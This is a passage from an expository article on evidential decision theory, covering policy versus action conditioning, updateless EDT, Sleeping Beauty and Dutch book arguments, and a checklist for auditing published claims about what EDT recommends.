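The two versions also assign different values to some plans in Newcomb's problem when the agent may look inside the closed box first. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the million is initially 50% likely to be there. Action-evidential EDT values looking and then taking one box at 500,000, because choosing to look is no evidence about the contents. Policy-evidential EDT values the same plan at 990,000, because taking one box later is evidence that the million is there. Both refuse to look, because either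 agent would take both boxes once it knew the contents and so can't count on carrying out the plan.

Policy-evidential EDT is therefore not updateless. It conditions on the history, so it takes both transparent boxes after seeing the million and pays the blackmailer after receiving the letter.

### What it means to condition on a plan

An updateless agent must evaluate the plan "if I see this, I do that" without assuming it has seen anything. Ordinary conditioning keeps only the cases where an event occurs, but it isn't obvious which cases fit a plan when the agent never makes the observation. Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, illustrates the problem with two possible observations and two possible acts, where each of the four combinations has probability 25%. The agent considers taking the first act if it makes the first observation.

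One reading rules out only the combination that breaks the plan, the first observation followed by the second act. The other three combinations then have a probability of 1/3 each, so the probability of the first observation falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Another reading raises the probability of the first act, given the first observation, to 1 and leaves the probability of the observation at 1/2. Garrabrant derives both by finding the probabilities that fit the plan and are closest to the prior, using a different measure of closeness for each. He prefers the second reading because the choice of act shouldn't change the probability of the observation.

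*The Happy Dance Problem*, a follow-up post, shows how badly the first reading can go wrong. *The Happy Dance Problem* concerns an agent with a 50% chance of receiving $1,000. If the money comes, the agent can do an embarrassing dance, which it would pay $100 to avoid. It initially expects to get the money and dance with probability 0.4, and to get the money and not dance with probability 0.1. Nothing rewards dancing, so the agent shouldn't do it. But the first reading gives

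V(dance if the money comes) = 900 × 0.4/0.9 = 400

V(don't dance if the money comes) = 1,000 × 0.1/0.6 ≈ 167

A plan not to dance rules out most of the cases with money, only because the agent expected to dance in them. On Garrabrant's preferred reading, the chance of money stays at 50%, so dancing is worth 450 and not dancing is worth 500.

A commenter objected that an updateless agent wouldn't expect itself to dance. The post's author replied that the first reading also supports an agent that is almost certain it will dance. A plan not to dance would then rule out nearly every case with money, so the agent would dance as expected.

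Garrabrant's reading fails for transparent boxes, as Garrabrant recognised, because there the agent's policy does affect how likely it is to see the million. It also fails for the blackmail letter. Suppose that, before any letter arrives, the homeowner considers herself equally likely to be someone who would pay and someone who would refuse. The three ways of conditioning give these values:

| | Plan to pay | Plan to refuse |
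|---|---|---|
| Rule out only the cases that break the plan | −5,523 | −19,802 |
| Keep the chance of a letter fixed | −5,500 | −505,000 |
| Treat the plan as a fact about her that the predictor can detect | −10,990 | −10,000 |

Only the third way recommends refusing. On the second, her chance of getting a letter stays at 50% whatever she plans, so a plan to refuse appears to make termites about 50% likely. So "evaluate from the prior" doesn't determine a verdict unless we also specify how to condition on a plan.

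*The Happy Dance Problem* proposes a version of the third way, in which the agent's prior covers what its program would do on each possible input, including inputs it never receives. In the dance case, these facts about the program have no connection with the money, so the agent plans not to dance. With transparent boxes, the predictor connects them with the million, so the agent plans to leave the thousand. The post concedes that it is unclear where the agent would get its beliefs about such connections. Someone has to supply these beliefs, as with the causal graph for CDT.

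### Paying to avoid information

Evaluating after the evidence also leads EDT to pay to avoid learning what is in the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and critics compare this to acting like an ostrich. Isaacs and Levinstein consider it only mildly embarrassing, because the payment prevents the agent from later making a choice it now regards as worse. They offer another case in which the agent makes no later choice about the outcome.

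Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and the captors erase his memory of each. In each round a light flashes either red or green. It is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. He knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. In the version with the simplest calculation, the light is bright in one round and dim in the other, in a random order.

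John now sees a dim red light. Imagine 2,000 prisoners in his position, half of whom the captors will torture:

| | Facing torture and see dim red | Going free and see dim red | Chance of torture given dim red |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pay on red | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |
| None pay | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Paying lowers John's probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points, so EDT recommends it if he values that reduction at more than a dollar. But the captors torture 1,000 prisoners either way. The payers have only arranged to see more red lights, which makes each red light weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying for false migraine warnings so that each warning is weaker evidence of a migraine.

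Defenders of EDT have a harder time explaining this case away than ordinary Newcomb's problem, where they can say that people who take EDT's advice end up rich. In this case, payers suffer torture as often as everyone else and also lose money. Noticing an urge wouldn't help, because the meaning of the red light depends on John's actual choice in the other round. The case also needs no predictor with unusual powers, only John's knowledge that he acts consistently.

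If the agent evaluates policies before the first round, evidential decision theory no longer recommends paying. The chance of torture is 50% under either policy, so paying only costs money. An agent that chooses a policy in advance also doesn't need to pay to avoid information in Newcomb's problem, since it can plan to take one box whatever it learns.

### Reasons for and against updating

The case for updating is that the agent has the evidence. Someone who can see both the million and the thousand knows exactly what each act will bring, and leaving the thousand makes them a thousand dollars poorer. The policy of leaving it has a high average value, but that average includes cases where the box is empty, and they can see that it isn't. A defender of updating can add that good reasons for a belief don't disappear because acting on the belief has awkward results. *In defense of anthropically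 updating EDT* argues this way for certain rules for updating on evidence about one's own place in the world, which it says are justified independently of how well they combine with EDT.

An agent choosing by policy can be certain that the box is full and still leave the thousand, because leaving it was part of the best policy. So this argument doesn't show that the agent is ignoring the facts. The agent does give up the principle that it should act on its certainty about the box.

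The argument for choosing a whole policy is that it does better when judged in advance. An agent that reliably follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand doesn't need contracts or threats to keep it from changing its mind. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory and inspired much of the later work on this idea. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the conflict between evaluating before and after the evidence with counterfactual mugging, a case in which agents following either EDT or CDT would agree to a deal beforehand but refuse to honour it later.

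In one version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, if the predictor is never wrong. After tails, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0.

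The value of a policy depends on which of the agent's beliefs are used to evaluate it. Suppose the agent believed yesterday that the coin was fair, but learned this morning, before the toss, that it lands heads only once in 2,000 tosses. Given this morning's beliefs, paying is worth 500 − 999.50 = −499.50, so the agent should refuse, but given yesterday's beliefs it should pay. Telling the agent to act on the policy it would have wanted doesn't settle which verdict is right. If the agent should go back to the beliefs it held before it learned of the coin's bias, it needs a reason to stop there and not go back further, to a prior that takes no account of anything it has learned.

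The examples also differ in how strongly they support evaluating policies. Leaving the thousand in a transparent box and paying after tails both mean accepting a known loss, and many people will reject them for that reason. Refusing the blackmailer involves no such loss, because paying can't remove the termites. But CDT also recommends refusing, even after the letter arrives. Someone who dislikes EDT's advice about the letter could therefore either evaluate policies in advance or switch to CDT, and this example alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

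### Whether the updateless version is still EDT

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* defines updateless EDT as the result of asking an EDT agent to choose a policy as soon as it comes into existence. Demski says this version handles the blackmail letter correctly, so the letter is no longer a reason to prefer CDT to every form of EDT. But updateless EDT doesn't help the smoking robots.

If an agent actually chooses its policy at the start, ordinary EDT covers the choice. The act is adopting the policy, and K is what the agent knows at that time. A homeowner who follows EDT and hears about the predictor before it examines her would bind herself to refuse, if she could.

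The case is harder when the homeowner first considers the matter after receiving the letter. She may ask which policy she would have adopted earlier, and refuse to pay on that basis. This rule differs from EDT, which conditions on her total evidence. That evidence now includes the letter, so under EDT she should pay. It is still natural to place her rule in the same family as EDT, because it ranks options by conditional expected utility, without using do(a).

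## Agents who may have copies or lost memories

An agent's total evidence normally includes who it is and what day it is. But an agent that has copies or gaps in its memory may know a great deal about the world without knowing which of several people it is or which of several occasions this is. Beliefs about who and when one is are called self-locating beliefs. K then includes the fact that the agent is here now, having these experiences, but EDT doesn't specify how to update on that fact, and different updating rules can lead EDT to opposite verdicts.

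### Sleeping Beauty

Adam Elga published the standard case in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

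Halfers answer 1/2. David Lewis argued that Beauty knew all along that she would wake up, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. The two sides divide her confidence as follows:

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
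| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Elga also argued that the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, her confidence that the untossed fair coin would land heads should be 1/2. The thirder's figures give this result, but by Lewis's figures her confidence should rise to 2/3. "Double halfers" avoid this by staying at 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, but they have to give up ordinary conditioning.

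Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, calls thirding the dominant view but sides with Lewis, who answers 1/2. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, although the coin lands heads half the time. Zhang thinks that counting awakenings makes tails look likelier in the same misleading way. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against Lewis using only principles that his followers accept. In Ackermans's version, Beauty dreams before she wakes. Her confidence in heads is 1/2 during the dream and, Ackermans argues, falls below 1/2 once she learns that someone has woken her today. The dispute is unresolved, so evaluators have no agreed probability to use.

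### One bet and four verdicts

Suppose a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet at each awakening that wins her 1 if the coin landed tails and loses her 3 if heads. She cares about her total winnings. Since she has the same evidence whenever she wakes, accepting now is evidence that she also accepts at any other awakening. EDT therefore counts both bets if the coin landed tails. CDT counts only the present bet, because accepting it has no effect on whether she accepts the other.

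| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = +1/3, accept | 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3, refuse |
| Halfer | 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3 = −1/2, refuse | 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −1, refuse |

On Sunday, a plan to accept the bet whenever she wakes has an expected value of 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3 = −1/2. Only the thirder who uses EDT accepts the bet, even though she would have rejected this plan on Sunday.

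She does so because she counts the second awakening twice. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, she loses 3 at each of 500 heads awakenings and gains 1 at each of 1,000 tails awakenings, for a total of −500. The thirder using EDT gives each of the 1,500 awakenings equal weight, but credits each tails awakening with 2, the winnings from both days. Her total is 1,000 × 2 − 500 × 3 = +500, or 1/3 per awakening. The extra awakening makes her consider tails twice as likely as heads, and it also doubles what she expects to win if the coin landed tails.

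The pairings also differ in how large a loss on heads an agent would risk for a gain of 1 on tails. Judged on Sunday, any loss below 2 is worth risking. Thirders using CDT and halfers using EDT have the same limit, because both groups count the extra awakening once. The limit is 4 for thirders using EDT and 1 for halfers using CDT.

These figures assume that Beauty is certain to make the same choice on both days. Let d be her probability of accepting on the other day if she accepts now, minus that probability if she refuses now. A thirder using EDT then values the bet at 2/3 × (1 + d) − 1, so she accepts only if d is above 1/2. If she cared only about the money she won today, she would value the bet at −1/3 and refuse, as CDT recommends.

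### Which pairings escape a sure loss

Critics of a belief rule often look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Two philosophers, Christopher Hitchcock and Rachael Briggs, each devised one for Beauty. Both consist of a bet on Sunday and another that the bookmaker repeats at every awakening:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
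| Hitchcock's bet on Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each awakening | +10 | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs's bet on Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs's bet at each awakening | −20 | +5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A few cents added to each payoff would make the victim strictly prefer to accept. The bookmaker can use Hitchcock's bets to exploit a halfer who follows CDT, because on waking she weighs +10 against −10. A halfer who follows EDT weighs +10 against −20 and refuses the bet. The bookmaker can use Briggs's bets to exploit a thirder who follows EDT, because she values the second bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0 before the cents are added.

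Briggs also proved in 2010 that the other two pairings, the thirder using CDT and the halfer using EDT, are immune to Dutch books. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains that both pairings accept a bet exactly when

Σ Cr(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0, summed over the possible worlds W

Here Cr(W) is the halfer's probability for world W, N(W) is the number of awakenings in it, and X(W) is what a single bet pays there. The thirder using CDT gets the factor N(W) from her probabilities, while the halfer using EDT gets it from the number of bets she expects to make. A thirder using EDT multiplies by N(W) twice, and a halfer using CDT leaves it out.

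A fair Dutch book mustn't rely on information that Beauty lacks. A bookmaker could trap a thirder by selling her a bet on heads on Sunday and a bet on tails on Monday but not Tuesday. But if she knew this plan, she would learn from the second offer that it was Monday, and she would refuse it. Hitchcock therefore has the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty and take the same drug, so that he never knows more than she does.

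A Dutch book may also be weak evidence of irrationality. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares this kind of betting with a Prisoner's Dilemma between clones, in which both open a box if they follow CDT, although both would do better if neither did. Anyone who accepts CDT's verdict in that dilemma has little reason to worry about Hitchcock's bets.

In *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Abramowitz (2025) objects that the usual Dutch books assume an agent who maximises expected money, and such an agent would bet everything she owns on a slightly favourable coin. Abramowitz instead considers an agent who accepts a bet only if it raises the growth rate of her wealth, and proves that a thirder who follows this rule is safe from Dutch books and a halfer is not. However, both agents assess one bet at a time, as CDT does. A halfer who counted all the bets she expected to make would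 accept the same bets as Abramowitz's thirder, so the result doesn't count against pairing halfing with EDT.

### Conitzer's sure-loss argument

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has exactly the same information at every awakening. This assumption fails in Michael Titelbaum's version of the case, where Beauty sees a red sheet of paper on one day and a blue one on the other, with the roll of a fair die determining the order. A halfer usually updates by ruling out only the worlds in which she never has her present experience. Seeing red therefore rules out the half of the heads worlds in which she wakes once and sees blue, but none of the tails worlds, in which she sees both colours. Her confidence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the colour seems irrelevant to the coin toss.

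A halfer using EDT now accepts the bet she refused before. Her choice on seeing red is evidence of what she does on seeing blue, so she values the bet at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = +1/3. On Sunday, the plan to accept the bet is still worth −1/2.

Some halfers would reject that way of updating. They could treat the present awakening as a random draw from all of Beauty's awakenings in the actual world, which keeps her confidence in heads at 1/2 whatever colour she sees. Conitzer therefore built a case in which halfers and thirders should agree on the probabilities. Beauty always wakes twice, and two fair coins determine the colour of her room:

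1. The first coin makes Monday's room white or black.
2. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

In a white room, three possibilities remain, and each has probability 1/3. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. So the probability that the second coin landed "opposite" is 2/3. The bookmaker offers one bet before the experiment and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

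| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in a white or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Beauty accepts the first bet, which is worth +1 on average. If she uses EDT and wakes in a white room, she treats accepting the second bet as evidence that she also accepts it in a black room. She therefore values it at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4 and accepts. By symmetry, she also accepts in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2. If she uses CDT, she values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it.

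Conitzer traces the error to a kind of selection bias. In the white room, Beauty counts what she would win in a black room if the second coin landed "opposite". But she has ruled out the world with a black room followed by a grey one, the only world in which accepting in a black room loses money.

### Replies to the argument

Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about what she does in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, since we expect someone who is kind to a person on their left to be kind to people on their right too. We can also stipulate that a brain examination has shown that room colour doesn't affect her decisions. The link between her choices needn't be perfect. If accepting in one room raises her probability of accepting in the other by d, the second bet is worth 6d − 2, so EDT recommends it whenever d is above 1/3.

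The case doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces the single Beauty with two psychological twins, one for white rooms and one for black, who share a bank account and can't communicate. Each twin reasons as Beauty did, and together they lose 2. Conitzer concedes that a sure loss less clearly makes agents irrational when there are two of them, though these two want exactly the same thing. The argument also doesn't seem to apply where the act is evidence about a lesion or a prediction. Conitzer suggests that defenders of EDT might restrict the theory to those cases, but doubts that the result would be coherent.

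*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a more general reply to Dutch books. If Beauty can commit on Sunday to what she will do when she wakes, under EDT she should accept only the first of Briggs's bets, which avoids the sure loss. If she can't, she has good reason when she wakes to think the second bet is favourable, whatever she did on Sunday. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but she never had the chance to evaluate them as a whole.

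This makes the thirder's position consistent, but she will want to restrict her own later choices. In the bet that gains 1 on tails and loses 3 on heads, she would pay up to 1/2 on Sunday to stop herself from betting. Updateless EDT doesn't have this problem because it ranks policies using the prior.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proposes a related remedy for AI agents and teams. The agent still controls only its present decision, but it evaluates that decision by its effect on expected utility as calculated before the game began. Under EDT the decision applies to every occasion on which the agent has the same information, while under CDT it applies to only one. Beauty then doesn't need to assign a probability to its being Monday. The agent also doesn't need beliefs about being in situations that its own plan would prevent, where the usual calculation can divide by zero.

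### The calculator case

Double counting can happen even when the number of awakenings is the same in every world. Christiano describes a mathematical statement that an agent initially considers 50% likely to be true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that the statement is true. The agent can take a bet that gains 1 if the statement is true and loses 1,000 if it is false. Suppose that N copies of the agent, spread across a huge universe, each use their own calculator, and the agent cares about the copies' total winnings.

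If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see the same answer as the agent, and if it is false, 0.01N do. An agent that updates to 99% and then uses EDT values the bet at

0.99 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ +0.88N

and accepts. Before anyone used a calculator, the same plan was worth

0.5 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ −4.5N

The agent would risk up to 9,801 to gain 1, although odds of 99 to 1 seem right for a calculator that is 99% reliable. It has used the calculator's answer twice, first to revise its probability and then to work out how many copies are making the same bet.

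Christiano concludes that EDT shouldn't use updated beliefs. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that the evidence is used to estimate two different things, how likely the statement is to be true and how many agents' choices correlate with this one. It also points out that the problem arises only for an agent that cares about its copies. An agent that cared only about its own winnings would value the bet at 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and refuse it. It would be odd for the probability of a mathematical statement to depend on how much the agent cares about its copies.

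The verdict also depends on which copies' choices the agent treats as linked to its own. Suppose that copies whose calculators answer "false" can make the matching bet against the statement, and that the agent expects all the copies to choose as it does. Then if the agent bets, 99% of the copies win and 1% lose, whether or not the statement is true. The agent values betting at 0.99N − 10N, so it refuses. In Conitzer's case, however, a link between agents with different evidence caused the loss. The evaluator therefore has to specify which other agents' choices the agent's own choice is evidence about, and what bets those agents face.

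### What each pairing costs

A thirder using EDT has to accept bets that, on Sunday, she would have paid to avoid. But she can update her beliefs on evidence in the ordinary way, without changing them to suit her decision theory.

A halfer using EDT bets sensibly in the original case, but may have to hold strange beliefs. In a universe with enough copies, some calculator answers "true" whether or not the statement is true, so a halfer who rules out only worlds where nobody has her experience can rule out nothing and stays at 50%. She still bets at the right odds of 99 to 1, but she has learned nothing from a very reliable calculator. A halfer who treats herself as a random draw from the copies reaches 99%, but then double counts as the thirder does.

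The same pairing can also count copies too few times. In a case from *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, ten people wait in a room. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, they all do. Suppose everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that gains 5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. A halfer who sees that she has a red jacket may give heads a probability of 1/2. If she treats the others' choices as independent of hers, she values the bet at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = +2. But before the toss, accepting was worth 0.05 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 to each person. A thirder would give heads a probability of 1/11 and refuse the bet.

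A thirder who uses CDT avoids the losses from Briggs's and Conitzer's bets, but Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs bets that guarantee such an agent a loss in a more general version of Sleeping Beauty. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extend it to a Dutch book. These results make it hard to treat CDT as the safe alternative. Halfers who use CDT face the same objections and are also vulnerable to Hitchcock's bets.

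Self-locating beliefs can also change CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers an agent who suspects that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make the prediction. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If the agent cares about the real agent's winnings and treats its counterpart's choice as fixed, then under CDT it should take one box when it is more than about 0.1% confident of being the simulation.

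## Checking a claim that evidential decision theory recommends an act

Writers often claim that EDT recommends an act but don't give a specification. A reader can check such a claim by working out how strong the link between the act and the outcome would have to be for EDT to recommend the act, and then asking which assumptions make the link that strong.

Suppose an act brings a sure benefit b and is a sign of a harm of size c that it doesn't cause. EDT recommends against the act only if it raises the probability of the harm by more than b/c. In the smoking lesion table, smoking was worth 10 and cancer −100, so the threshold was 10 percentage points. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −1,000, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points.

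### The checklist

1. **Whose frequencies?** Find out which people the figures describe, and whether they came to the act in the way this agent would.
2. **What self-knowledge?** Add to K every urge, belief, habit and decision rule that the agent has noticed, and ask whether the act still tells it anything.
3. **Which act?** Decide whether the agent conditions on a movement, a decision or a conclusion, and check that each option has a probability above zero.
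4. **Which moment?** Establish what the agent has observed when it does the calculation, and whether it ranks single acts or whole policies.
5. **Which self-locating rule?** If the agent may have copies or lost memories, find out how it divides its confidence among them and which other choices it treats as linked to its own.

The claim holds if the link stays on the same side of the threshold under every answer that fits the story. Otherwise the claim needs a condition, such as "if the agent can't feel the craving".

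### Auditing published claims

In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) developed a diagram language for stating decision problems and solving them by EDT. In their version of the smoking lesion, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is worth 1 and death from cancer is worth −1,000. They conclude that EDT recommends not smoking, because a correlation between the desire and the act is "implicit" in the problem.

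Doubts about the reference class hardly matter here because the threshold is so low. If the population showed the same 35-point difference as the earlier table, the agent would need to be only 0.3% confident that its choice followed the population's pattern. The agent's self-knowledge matters much more. In this story, the gene leads to smoking by causing a desire to smoke. If that is the only route and the agent knows whether it has the desire, the tickle defence applies. The verdict therefore assumes that the agent doesn't know whether it wants to smoke. Di Lavore and Román say that EDT needs "careful modelling" to deal with this problem.

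Di Lavore and Román also report that EDT takes only one box when both boxes are transparent. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it takes both. The verdicts differ because the two papers answer the fourth question on the checklist differently. Yudkowsky and Soares first condition on the box being full, and taking both is then worth $1,000 more. Di Lavore and Román's general method conditions on the act without first fixing what the agent has seen, so taking one box is still evidence of the million. Since K includes everything the agent has observed, EDT's formula gives Yudkowsky and Soares's verdict.

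The third question matters here too. Di Lavore and Román's program for the ordinary Newcomb's problem discards every case in which the prediction and the choice differ. If an evaluator did the same with transparent boxes and then conditioned on seeing the million, taking both boxes would have probability zero, so its value would be undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by assuming that the agent assigns a nonzero probability to taking both boxes.

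The treatment of the smoking lesion in *Functional Decision Theory* shows how an assumption can go unnoticed. Smoking is worth $1,000 and survival $1,000,000. The lesion causes cancer in 99% of those who have it, and 1% of other people get cancer too. To find EDT's verdict, Yudkowsky and Soares reuse their probabilities for Newcomb's problem with new names, so that taking both boxes becomes smoking and the full box becomes survival. Abstaining is then worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000. But in their model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice matches its predisposition perfectly, so after the renaming everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody who abstains has it, even though they describe the lesion only as making people love smoking.

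To apply functional decision theory to the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares find that they must "formalize the problem a bit further". They add that the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has, and that the agent can't tell which one it is using. They then concede that the problem is unfair to EDT, because the probabilities are accurate only if the agent lives among people who decide in some other way and is unaware of both this and its own desires. They advise philosophers to abandon the problem, but in their abstract they still cite it as a case in which their theory achieves more utility than EDT.

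Some claims give the direction of the evidence but not its strength. Everitt and colleagues introduce their parasite example by saying that petting a kitten is evidence of infection, so EDT recommends against it. With the petting rates from their sequential version, petting would raise the probability of infection from 20% to 80% if everyone met a kitten. EDT would then recommend against petting only if the harm of infection were more than about 1.67 times the benefit of petting. The sequential version meets this condition because the harm is ten times the benefit.

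*Egan and Agents* discusses an example by the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and gets migraines. A pre-migraine state makes people eat chocolate and always gives them a migraine later, but the chocolate itself is harmless. Chocolate is worth 1 to Coco and a migraine −100. He puts the probability of the state at 90% if he eats chocolate and 20% if he doesn't. Eating then has an expected value of −89 and refusing −20, so on the usual reading EDT recommends refusing.

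Price disagrees, arguing that someone who refuses chocolate to avoid bad news belongs to a different group from people who never wanted any. Coco does not know how common the state is in his group, so Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

But Price's reading gives this verdict only if the 90% figure doesn't apply to Coco either. If eating chocolate still makes the state 90% likely, EDT recommends eating only if refusing makes it more than 89% likely. Refusing can't make it that likely, because Coco's initial probability of being in the state is 25%, which must lie between the probability if he eats and the probability if he refuses. If the probability is 25% whatever he does, eating is worth −24 and refusing −25, so EDT recommends eating.

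Disputes about the HIV drug have the same structure. In the online discussion where Ilya Shpitser raised that case, one participant said that EDT recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem because cancer is more likely given smoking. Another expected a sound version of EDT to agree with CDT about the drug, because the doctor's choice and the outcome have no common cause that she hasn't taken into account. The second claim is easier to check because the participant gave the condition it depends on.

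| Claim | Assumption that is easy to miss | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Di Lavore and Román: EDT abstains from smoking | The agent doesn't know whether it wants to smoke | It knows, and the gene works only through the desire |
| Di Lavore and Román: EDT takes one of two transparent boxes | The agent doesn't condition on the million it sees | It conditions on the million first |
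| *Functional Decision Theory*: EDT abstains from smoking | Smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, for this agent too | The agent knows that its own choice has no link with the lesion |
| Everitt and colleagues: EDT leaves the kitten alone | Infection is bad enough to outweigh the pleasure of petting | Infection is mild, or the agent has already noticed its attraction to cats |
| *Egan and Agents*: on the usual reading, EDT refuses chocolate | The 90% and 20% figures apply to Coco | Coco's choice is no evidence about the pre-migraine state |
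| Shpitser: EDT withholds the HIV drug | The doctor's probabilities equal the raw death rates | She conditions on the vital sign and knows how earlier doctors decided |
| Another participant: EDT gives the HIV drug | Nothing unrecorded links her choice to the patient's health | Her choice strongly tracks signs of poor health that she hasn't consciously noticed |

### How intuition fills the gaps

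Few evaluators go through these questions explicitly. They usually have a sense of which correlations are spurious and set the probabilities accordingly. A critic of EDT in the same online discussion used the example of a man in bed to argue that EDT itself can't do this.

The man wakes at a random time in a dark room without a clock. In the past he has always gone back to sleep if it was before seven and got up if it was later. His boss gets up at seven, and he is late for work only if the boss arrives first. Staying in bed is therefore evidence that it is early and that the boss is still asleep. Nobody thinks this is a good reason to stay in bed. But the case has the same form as Newcomb's problem, because in both a hidden fact influences the agent's choice and what somebody else does. The critic argued that EDT could treat the two cases differently only if its mathematics depended on the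 names of the variables.

A defender replied that people normally decide whether to get up by looking at the clock, so the correlation doesn't apply to someone who can't see one. The critic answered that we can stipulate a correlation that doesn't depend on clocks. But then the man's choice must depend on some other cue that roughly indicates the time, perhaps how rested he feels. If he notices the cue, his choice gives him no further evidence about the time, but if he can't notice it, getting up is evidence that it is late. The names suggested how the correlation arose, which helped the defender, but an evaluator can put that information into the specification.

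Evaluators can also change the rule itself to get the verdict they want. *Egan and Agents* does this with "fictive" conditional credences. When a feature is correlated with the agent's choice but causally independent of it, the agent replaces its real conditional credences with equal fictive ones, by default the average of the real ones. Coco's 90% and 20% both become 55%, so eating is worth −54 and refusing −55. Any other equal value would also favour eating by 1.

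The paper's other main example, from the philosopher Andy Egan, tests what the common probability should be. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. In the paper's figures, a world without psychopaths is worth 20 to him if he survives, dying is worth −100, and being a psychopath subtracts another 10. He considers himself 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 20% likely if he doesn't. Ordinary EDT values pressing at −97 and not pressing at −2. If the probability is 55% for both acts, the values are −51.5 and −5.5, so Paul still doesn't press the button.

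The author considers using Paul's initial credence of 25% instead of the average, but objects that Paul would then press. The author is therefore choosing the probability partly to get the desired verdict. The objection also fails on the paper's own figures, because at 25% pressing is worth −12.5 and not pressing −2.5. Paul would press only if the shared probability were below one in six. The author also allows an agent worried about risk to use 90% in both places, and doesn't settle whether rationality requires any particular choice.

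The requirement that the credences be equal has better support. Coco knows that eating won't change whether he is in the pre-migraine state. The author argues that EDT ranks his options by a difference between them that he knows doesn't exist. This is a reason to revise EDT that doesn't depend on any feeling about chocolate. But defenders of CDT give a similar reason, so someone who accepts EDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem is unlikely to be persuaded.

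### Whether an intuition about a verdict is a reason

In his March 2026 essay *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni argues against working back from verdicts. He imagines a friend who has played a new dice game at a casino. The friend couldn't work out the odds because the rules were too complicated, but playing seemed like the right choice, so the friend assigned a high probability to winning and concluded that the game had positive expected value. An evaluator who lowers P(cancer | smoke) until EDT recommends smoking makes the same mistake.

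DiGiovanni takes the verdict that you should choose an act to mean that you have decisive reasons for choosing it. If the verdict is justified, those reasons must justify it, and a strong feeling in its favour adds no further justification. Intuitions about verdicts are still useful for finding possible reasons, but we then have to judge those reasons on their merits.

DiGiovanni uses the smoking lesion as one example. Like most people, he feels strongly that the agent should smoke, and he traces this to the idea that choosing isn't about managing the news. He also feels strongly that he should cooperate with a psychological twin, because it is logically guaranteed that the twin will do the same. But that reason also sounds like managing the news, so he has to ask which of the two reasons he really accepts, and he allows that he may end up embracing news management. He would have missed this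 conflict if he had only looked for a theory that recommends smoking and cooperating.

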